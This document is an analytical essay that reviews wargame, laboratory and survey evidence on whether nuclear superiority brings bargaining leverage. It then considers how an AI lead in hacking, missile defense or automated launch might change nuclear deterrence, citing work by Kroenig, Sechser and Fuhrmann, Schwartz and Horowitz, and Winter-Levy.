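No published survey experiment seems to have randomly varied the number of warheads on each side, though researchers have varied casualties, the wording of threats and the level of public support. The closest evidence comes from a wargame that varied how vulnerable each side was, and from laboratory games that people played for money.

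### A wargame with an unequal vulnerability

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) reports on a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Thailand. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second scenario, the neighbor had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

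The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the team learned that the neighbor had one that would work against them.

| Who had the cyberattack | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
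| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |
| Only the neighbor | 28% | 0% |

Blocking the opponent's launch would protect a state more directly than building extra warheads, so this experiment is a fairly good test of the first half of Kroenig's argument, that superiority makes a state bolder. The teams with the advantage took more nuclear risks. Among teams that were vulnerable and had no cyberattack of their own, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons.

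The evidence is stronger for nuclear use than for alerts. The result for nuclear use comes from only nine or ten teams, but all of them had the cyberattack, which would rarely happen by chance. If the four groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a difference in alerts as large as the one observed about one time in five.

Unlike with a lead in warheads, players didn't know how long the cyberattack would keep working, so they had a reason to act before it stopped. The researchers also deliberately made it more powerful than a real one would probably be.

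The game provides much less support for the second half of Kroenig's argument, that the weaker side gives way. No opponent responded to the teams' plans, so nobody could win or lose. Few teams wanted to surrender the region, so vulnerability seems to have made players cautious about nuclear weapons without making them give up what they were defending. Some vulnerable teams tried to compensate by automating their nuclear forces or letting lower-level commanders launch them. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate if the neighbor disabled its command system, and planned to tell the neighbor. That might restore deterrence, but it would also make accidental war more likely.

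### Playing for money

Laboratory games involve real losses, though small ones. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) had pairs of players earn money over 12 rounds. In each round, a player could buy one "rocket" for A$1. The player with more rockets could spend another A$1.50 to wipe out the opponent's past earnings and 90 percent of their future earnings. If both players had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both players. Striking earned nothing, so players who cared only about money would never have done it.

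In one version, one player started half a rocket ahead, so the two could never be equal, and strikes rose sharply. Strikes were much less common when players couldn't see how many rockets the other had.

The players in the unequal version earned their money separately and had nothing to bargain over, so that version can't show whether a lead wins disputes. In another version, players bargained over their earnings, which made conflict less likely. The game also assumes that even half a rocket's lead allows a perfect disarming strike, which Jervis and Glaser would say real arsenals don't allow. If a lead did allow one in reality, the experiment suggests that the danger would be an attack by the stronger side, perhaps from fear that the weaker side would catch up.

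Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, studied something closer to a nuclear monopoly. Two players exchanged offers on how to split 100 tokens. In some versions, if negotiations failed, one player could devastate the other's payoff while greatly reducing their own. Players with this option did not earn significantly more overall, but their opponents earned considerably less. With the option available, more pairs reached agreement, but mainly in cases where the two would have earned as much or more in total without a deal. Some players used the option, which hurt both sides.

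This fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that a weapon can be terrible for the target without being of much use to its owner. The one exception was that visibly activating the option could make an opponent who was bargaining especially hard more willing to compromise. Taking a step toward using the option was therefore more useful than simply having it, as brinkmanship theory would suggest.

Brinkmanship theory also assumes that people calculate their risks sensibly. *Escalation Bargaining*, another laboratory study, compared an ordinary game of chicken with one in which players could escalate first. Contrary to the paper's rational-choice analysis, outcomes that both players could have improved on were significantly more common when players could escalate.

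### Are 50 million deaths worse than 10 million?

Kroenig's theory depends on leaders treating a very bad war as clearly better than an even worse one. The best experimental evidence on this comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a June 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review* based on a survey of 2,957 American adults. Respondents read about a difficult ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. The options were to continue the war or to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which in most versions would save all the American troops who would otherwise die. The researchers randomly varied the expected troop deaths, from 100 to 40,000, and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

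About 31.6 percent supported using the bomb that would kill 100,000, and 27.6 percent supported using the one that would kill 2 million. The gap probably isn't due to chance, but four percentage points is a small drop for 20 times as many deaths.

The difference between the bombs mattered much more when the same people then saw them side by side. Only about one in eight of those who wanted a nuclear strike chose the larger bomb. Among people who had first seen only the larger bomb, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, because the smaller one now looked moderate. One respondent described the smaller bomb as "kind of like a bargain".

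This numbness would shrink the advantage of superiority. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 10 million people in Norland and 50 million in Sudland, and that the stakes are the same as in the original island dispute. If leaders weigh deaths in strict proportion, war is worth −10 to Norland and −50 to Sudland, so Norland will accept a risk of up to 18 percent and Sudland only 4 percent. If 50 million deaths feel only a little worse than 10 million, say −12, Sudland will accept up to 15 percent. Norland's lead in resolve then falls from 14 points to three, even though the physical damage is the same.

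People were also less willing to use the bomb to cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, although it saved 8,000 troops either way. Similarly, a missile defense that reduced the deaths in a nuclear war from 50 million to 40 million might do less for a leader's confidence than one that reduced them from 10 million to zero. The result supports Glaser's side on how people bargain, but it doesn't counter Kroenig's argument that a government ought to save the 10 million.

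The evidence is indirect, because the 100,000 and 2 million deaths were among foreign civilians. Kroenig's theory is mostly about deaths among a leader's own people, which respondents cared much more about, but nobody was asked to imagine losing tens of millions of fellow citizens. The number of civilian deaths mattered more in some conditions. When expected troop deaths reached 40,000, half of respondents supported the smaller bomb and 36 percent the larger. The effect of presentation should also make both sides of the debate cautious. A president who saw estimates of American and Russian deaths side by side might think the American advantage large, while one who saw only the American figure might hardly notice it.

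Personality made far more difference than the death toll. The researchers asked about punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. About 10 percent of the least punitive respondents supported the bomb that would kill 100,000, compared with 47 percent of the most punitive. If leaders differ anywhere near as much, who is in office may matter more than which country would lose more people.

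### Do people know who is ahead?

A lead in warheads can affect only the decisions of people who know about it. When CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, told Americans how many nuclear weapons their country has, nearly half said the number was larger than they had expected, and one in eight said it was smaller. A majority also said that other countries had more than they had expected. This suggests that most people don't have the numbers in mind when they answer questions about nuclear war, though someone who underestimates every arsenal could still know which is the largest.

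Officials know more, though Cold War archives show that they often misjudged the balance too. The wargame's players learned about the cyberattack from a briefing, so they could be surer of it than a real government would be about an enemy's submarines.

People respond to whether an opponent can hit back at all. Fewer respondents are willing to use nuclear weapons in surveys where the enemy also has them than in surveys where it has none. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, an antiwar group's summary of two survey experiments, reports that an explicit risk of retaliation reduced support for a nuclear strike. This fits the finding that Kennedy's advisers thought a good deal about Soviet retaliation in 1962. This evidence doesn't show that people would fear 1,000 surviving warheads more than 100.

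### What makes a threat believable?

People may consider more than warheads when they judge a nuclear threat. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the British Parliament and government officials in the United States and Britain, and varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. Strong public support made participants more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. Public support had less effect on whether they would retaliate for a nuclear attack, but it strongly affected how credible they found other countries' nuclear threats. The study didn't vary the arsenals, so we can't tell whether a warhead advantage would have mattered as much.

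How a leader words a threat affects how much abandoning it hurts the leader. In an experiment with 1,001 American adults, a fictional president learned that North Korea was about to use chemical weapons. Depending on the version, the president made no threat, promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options open, or explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. North Korea then killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops on Okinawa, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

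A president who made the vague threat and then used conventional weapons was no less popular than one who had made no threat. After an explicit nuclear threat, using conventional weapons significantly reduced approval. Respondents disapproved more when the president followed the vague threat with a nuclear strike than with a conventional one. Neither threat made them more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

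Fearon's argument about public threats implies that if a leader can back down from a vague threat this easily, making one adds little credibility. That may partly explain the record of real nuclear threats, many of which were hints, test explosions or alerts. But the experiment was about deterrence, and the president in it always retaliated in some way. A leader who made a vague demand and then did nothing might be much less popular.

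A credible threat can also provoke resistance. In the winter of 2023, interviewers surveyed people in person in Pakistan and by phone in India about an escalating crisis over Kashmir. The scenarios included low-yield (less powerful) nuclear weapons, which Pakistan has developed to make its threats more believable. Respondents found a threat to use these weapons credible, but substantial numbers in both countries were willing to retaliate with nuclear weapons or to use them first. This was especially true of people who felt much more warmly toward their compatriots than toward people in the rival country. Vivid information about radiation and burns made this group less eager to retaliate.

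In the resolve model, a more believable threat raises the risk of continuing, making a state more likely to concede. These answers suggest that some people instead react to danger by wanting to hit harder. The researchers worry that India's public would push its leaders toward escalation in a crisis. They may be right, but the survey didn't vary which country had more warheads, so it can't show whether the weaker side would be more willing to stop.

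### Can volunteers stand in for presidents?

Ordinary citizens are probably more willing to use nuclear weapons than the people who would advise a president. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and on American military officers and strategists after it. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Logan's explanation is that most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them. Citizens who knew or cared about the subject answered more like the experts.

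This explanation is plausible, but people who choose to learn about nuclear weapons may already have been more cautious. If the explanation is right, survey answers are least reliable as a guide to a serious crisis, when everyone would be thinking about nuclear war. The answers also vary between surveys. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an earlier survey that used the same Iranian scenario, with 20,000 American troops at risk, and found that respondents did not consider a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians worse than a ground offensive. In the 2026 article, support for that strike reached only 50 percent, even with 40,000 troops at risk.

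Surveys of the public still help us understand leaders, because Smetana and colleagues found that officials respond to public opinion. The surveys are more useful for learning what makes people bolder or more cautious than for predicting how often a government would use nuclear weapons or back down. The wargame is a better substitute for a real crisis, because experienced people argued in groups for about three hours and had to agree on a plan. But about one in five of the teams with a one-sided advantage used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, while no government has used them in any crisis since 1945. In May 2025, India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days without using nuclear weapons, although many of their citizens had told interviewers they would be willing to use them.

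## What does the record imply for a state whose edge comes from AI?

No state in the crisis data had a lead in artificial intelligence. How the record applies to a state with such a lead depends on which of the previously studied advantages AI would give it.

Hacking is the clearest example so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12. The institute had not planted any weaknesses in the network, but it had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network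 until April. A government that had such a model several months before its rivals might have a real advantage, though the test used a company network, not a military one.

AI could also help a state less directly, for example by finding missile launchers in satellite images. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

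### Which advantages would AI supply?

Downes and Glaser list six things that should affect whether a state makes a nuclear threat: the nuclear balance, the conventional balance, its own vulnerability to nuclear attack, how much it cares about the dispute, whether it cares more than the target does, and how strongly norms against nuclear use restrain it. An AI lead would mainly change the state's vulnerability and its conventional strength, but it would not make the state care more about a disputed island.

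AI might also help a state judge how far its rival will go, which makes four links to the variables in the earlier studies:

| What AI might improve | What the studies found | Do they cover an AI lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strength | No clear effect between nuclear powers, though local strength fits the results in Cuba and Berlin | Partly |
| Expected damage in a nuclear war | States with more warheads won more often, but the result is fragile | Poorly, because they counted warheads and not damage |
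| The rival's ability to retaliate | Mixed results for nuclear monopoly, and a tentative advantage for states with second-strike capability | Hardly, because almost no nuclear-armed rival was close to being disarmed |
| Knowledge of the rival's resolve | Nothing | No, because nobody recorded what each side knew |

Conventional strength is the most familiar of these. If AI gave Norland better drones and faster planning, Norland could seize the island, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory implies that its threat to do so would be more believable than a nuclear threat. But their data do not show that stronger challengers succeed more often, perhaps because strong states demand more.

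Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, including some in which nobody made an explicit threat. According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states won territorial concessions in 35 percent of their disputes and other states in 36 percent. Nuclear states fought or threatened to fight over territory 23 times after 1945, and 70 percent of those confrontations brought no major gain. The 23 confrontations come from only seven disputes, so they are weaker evidence than 23 separate disputes would be. Still, they don't suggest that powerful states can easily redraw borders.

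Strong states that get their way often do so by fighting, as the United States did in Kuwait in 1991. Fighting a nuclear-armed rival is much more dangerous. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea. Yet neither rival gives way on what it cares about most. These cases suggest that if AI only made the United States richer and its army stronger, the country would win few further concessions from either of them.

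Knowing a rival's resolve could help a state even if the balance of forces stayed the same. In the game theorist's example, the strong challenger demanded 90 percent of a territory from every defender and failed half the time, because half of them would give up only 81. If it could learn from AI-assisted intelligence which kind of defender it faced, it could demand 81 from those defenders and 90 from the rest. It would get 85.5 percent on average, about the same as before, but all its threats would succeed and it would never have to fight.

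The same knowledge can make a state more cautious, as intercepted Russian communications may have made the United States in 2022. If Norland learned that Sudland was willing to run more risk than Norland was, Norland's best move would be to concede at once.

### How much retaliation would AI have to block?

The formula for resolve shows how much an AI lead might add to a state's willingness to run risks. Let winning be worth 1 and submitting −1, and let *D* be the damage the state expects from a nuclear war, so that disaster is worth −*D*. The greatest risk worth running is then

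R = 2/(1 + D)

Suppose the rival's full retaliation would do 100 units of damage, and AI lets the state block some of it, whether by destroying weapons, jamming orders or shooting down missiles:

| Share of retaliation blocked | Expected damage | Greatest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 4% |
| 75% | 25 | 8% |
| 90% | 10 | 18% |
| 95% | 5 | 33% |
| 99% | 1 | 100% |

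Blocking half of the retaliation raises the risk of nuclear war the state would accept by only two percentage points, while going from 50 to 90 percent raises it by another 14. At 99 percent, nuclear war would be no worse for the state than submitting, so it would accept any risk.

Winter-Levy says that most academics see little use in being able to destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, while the US government has long favored limiting damage in this way. The formula supports the academics' view on small improvements and the government's on very large ones. But it assumes that a tenth of the warheads would do a tenth of the harm. If a tenth of the warheads would feel half as bad as the full attack, as Glaser's argument about economic collapse might suggest, blocking the other 90 percent would raise the tolerable risk only to 4 percent.

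A president's confidence in the system matters as much as its performance. If a system will stop either all of the retaliation or none of it, a president who thinks it has a 90 percent chance of working expects 10 units of damage, and the formula again gives a tolerable risk of 18 percent. If the president thinks the chance is only 50 percent, the tolerable risk falls to 4 percent. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept, without question, an AI system's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could test such a claim beforehand except in simulation, and a cautious president might give it much lower odds than the engineers do.

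The example has so far held the rival's resolve fixed, but a large lead could also raise it. Suppose a nuclear war is worth −200 to Sudland. If losing the island is worth −1, Sudland will run a risk of about 1 percent. But if Sudland expects that giving way will let Norland dictate everything afterward, giving way might be worth −40. Sudland's resolve would then be 41/201, or about 20 percent, which is higher than the 18 percent Norland reaches when nine-tenths of Sudland's retaliation is blocked. A state with a large AI lead would therefore do better to make a limited demand and convince its rival that it will stop there.

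The historical data contain very few cases in which one nuclear power could have blocked most of another's retaliation. The best candidates are the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1961 and 1962, when some American officials thought a first strike might work. The ICB coders credited each side with winning one of the two. In crises under nuclear monopoly, the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but most targets were weaker countries that had never had them. A major power about to lose its deterrent would be in a very different position, and might act before the loss was complete.

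### Showing the advantage without losing it

AI could give states more secret advantages, like the American tracking of Soviet submarines, which can't frighten a rival into conceding because the rival doesn't know about them. Winter-Levy notes that a state could use AI to learn more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and other countries might never notice. New missile defenses or underwater sensor networks would be visible for years during construction, which would give a rival reason to fear them but also time to respond.

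Revealing a capability weakens some weapons more than others. The American atomic bomb still worked after the Soviet Union learned of it, but many cyberattacks rely on a flaw that the target has not noticed. If Norland shut down part of Sudland's power grid for an hour to prove that it could, Sudland would search its networks and fix the flaws it found. Norland might still have other ways in, but it could not prove this to Sudland without revealing one of them.

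Demonstrating an attack on nuclear command systems would be even harder. Winter-Levy warns that malware in those systems could look like the start of a first strike and set off the escalation it was supposed to prevent. He adds that a state can't rehearse the attack on the real systems, so it may not know whether it would work.

A sudden demonstration would most resemble Downes and Glaser's surprise pathway, in which the target entered the dispute without considering the weapon. But a rival today would be unlikely to be as surprised as Japan was in 1945. Governments publish tests of the latest models, so a state that enters a crisis in late 2026 has probably considered what AI could do to it. A particular attack might still surprise it, but it would already have chosen to enter the crisis despite the general danger.

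### Four years of American monopoly

The closest precedent for a large technological lead between great powers is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union had several serious disputes in those years:

| Dispute | What the United States wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe, 1945–48 | Free elections in the countries the Soviet army had occupied | Communist governments took control |
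| Iran, 1946 | Soviet troops out of the north | They left in May |
| Turkey, 1946 | No Soviet bases on the Turkish Straits | Moscow stopped pressing for them |
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | International inspection before the United States gave up its bombs | Moscow refused and kept working on its own |
| Berlin, 1948–49 | To stay in the western half of the city | The Western powers supplied it by air until Moscow lifted the blockade |

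The United States did better at holding positions than at changing what the Soviet Union already controlled. That fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that nuclear weapons deter better than they compel. Iran is the main exception, because Soviet troops withdrew. President Truman later suggested that his threat to use the bomb had forced them out, but the Arms Control Association says he made no such threat. Iran had complained to the United Nations and promised Moscow a share in an oil company, either of which could explain the withdrawal.

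We can't tell how much the bomb contributed to the successes. Stalin may never have intended to fight over Turkey or attack the aircraft supplying Berlin. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. Moscow kept up the blockade for another ten months.

An obvious objection to the precedent is that Washington never really tried to use its monopoly. It made no explicit nuclear demand of Moscow, so these years are evidence about whether having the bomb brings influence even without threats, not about whether nuclear threats work. Winter-Levy says American leaders held back because they did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive attack and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Some people did propose going further, including the philosopher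 Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who suggested striking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*).

A state with an AI lead might be less restrained than one with a nuclear lead. Shutting down a port's computers kills far fewer people than bombing the port, so a government might do it over a dispute in which it would never consider nuclear weapons. The threat would be more believable for the same reason, but the target would also have less to fear.

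The American nuclear lead in the late 1940s was weaker than it looked, because the arsenal was small (about 50 bombs in mid-1948) and the Soviet army could have answered a nuclear attack by invading Western Europe. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China now has hundreds and Russia has thousands. Since the United States obtained so little from Moscow even when no Soviet bomb could reach it, there is good reason to doubt that an AI lead would bring large concessions from a rival that could still destroy American cities.

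The US nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the government expected. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. A government that doesn't know how long its lead will last can't easily decide whether to use it now or wait, and its rival has good reason to hide how close it is to catching up.

### Handing the launch decision to a machine

AI might also strengthen a threat by removing the human decision to carry it out. A leader may shrink from a suicidal launch, but a computer programmed to launch would do it. Automating the launch is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in Schelling's game of chicken.

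*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested this idea on British members of Parliament (MPs) and the British public. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he leaves the consequences vague. In a second, he says Russia will respond by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries, and that he will make the final decision. In a third, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and intelligence agencies confirm he has turned the system on.

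Explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague one. In the first survey of the public, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning and 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation had a less consistent effect:

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
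|---|---|---|---|
| More people expected Russia to carry it out | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Fewer people would defy it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| More people feared an accident | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

The results for MPs don't fit the theory well. In theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent with or without automation, and some still became less willing to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it. They also suggest that politicians might find it easier to justify backing down from such an unprecedented threat.

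Both explanations are plausible, but the effect itself is uncertain. Nine percentage points is about ten MPs. On the original seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. A two-sided test would roughly double that p-value. Each MP also read all three versions, and seeing options side by side can exaggerate the difference between them, as it did in the American survey about bombing Iran.

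The scenario also tells people that the system is real, which removes a large practical problem. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and ask how a government would prove that it had automated its arsenal. It would be unlikely to share the code, since an enemy could look for weaknesses in it. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim falsely that they have automated their arsenals. Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable chance that the claim is true might be enough to worry a target, but they did not test this.

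A state can make an automated threat without a lead in AI. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Moscow wanted to be sure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt states that fear such an attack, and a rival's AI lead would increase that fear. Norland's advantage could therefore lead Sudland to automate its forces, as some vulnerable teams tried to do in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues. That might make Sudland's threats more effective and an accidental war more likely.

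### The debate over AI and nuclear deterrence

Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether it could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, think it might. They distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents without disabling their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy.

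Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten to sabotage any AI project that might produce a strategic monopoly, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their historical evidence consists of analogies, such as Russell's proposal and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear program. The United States did not attack in either case, so the examples show that people consider preventive action but not that they usually take it. Stuxnet is better evidence for sabotage. The United States and Israel used this computer worm to damage an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

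Pimpale's argument rests on the cost of missile defense. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile cannot keep up with the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender could afford to keep building. He writes that a state that used such savings to escape retaliation would have "enormous leverage" because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

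Pimpale doesn't use the record of past crises, though it is directly relevant to the last step of his argument. Iraq in 1990 faced a country that could credibly threaten to win, and it refused to leave Kuwait. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's objection that warheads can't seize an island would not apply to the state Pimpale describes, which would be safe from retaliation and so could send its army. It would also have less need to threaten nuclear war. The best argument that an AI lead would bring leverage is therefore that it might provide both a stronger army and protection from retaliation. The United States has had both against many small countries but never against a major nuclear power.

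On the other side, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive in most circumstances, but are less sure what would happen if AI improved faster than other states could adapt. They use history more than the other participants do. Besides the American monopoly and North Korea, they cite the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, which the United States lost despite having far better technology. They also say that sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks have an extremely mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed states.

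The cases of Vietnam, the Taliban and North Korea show that technology doesn't automatically bring political control. But in all three the weaker side resisted, and weak states that quietly gave in would be easy to overlook. Vietnam and the Taliban had no nuclear weapons, so their success isn't evidence that nuclear deterrence protects weaker states. North Korea is a better example, but it can still retaliate, so we can't infer from its resistance what it would do if it lost that ability.

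James Fearon, who developed the theory of selection effects in crises, reaches a similar conclusion in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages, he argues, could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a good deal of hype in claims like those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

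A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI presents two possibilities. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". If AGI threatens deterrence, other states will take great risks to preserve their own deterrents, which is dangerous whoever wins. This is a useful warning to a government that expects an easy victory. But there are outcomes between these two. For example, a state that could block 90 percent of a rival's retaliation would gain some leverage but still have a great deal to fear.

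Leaders' beliefs about these capabilities could cause trouble before any of them exist. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do. The American fear of a "window of vulnerability" around 1980 supports his argument, because the Soviet Union lacked the capability that so many officials worried about. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its deterrent is about to disappear.

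The wargame by Schneider and colleagues gives a little evidence against this fear, because only teams that could launch the cyberattack used nuclear weapons. But Brundage has in mind a state that is losing its deterrent for good, and the vulnerable teams were not in that situation.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far the others have progressed. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Powell's model partly supports her, because in it crises occur only when states are unsure which of them is more resolute. Brundage objects that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Their views are hard to reconcile, because a state would need the secrecy that worries Kreps to protect a lead based on hacking or intelligence.

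Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop rather than on winning the AI race. Higgins and colleagues tentatively find in the crisis data that states whose forces could survive an attack won crises more often, which offers slight support for this advice.
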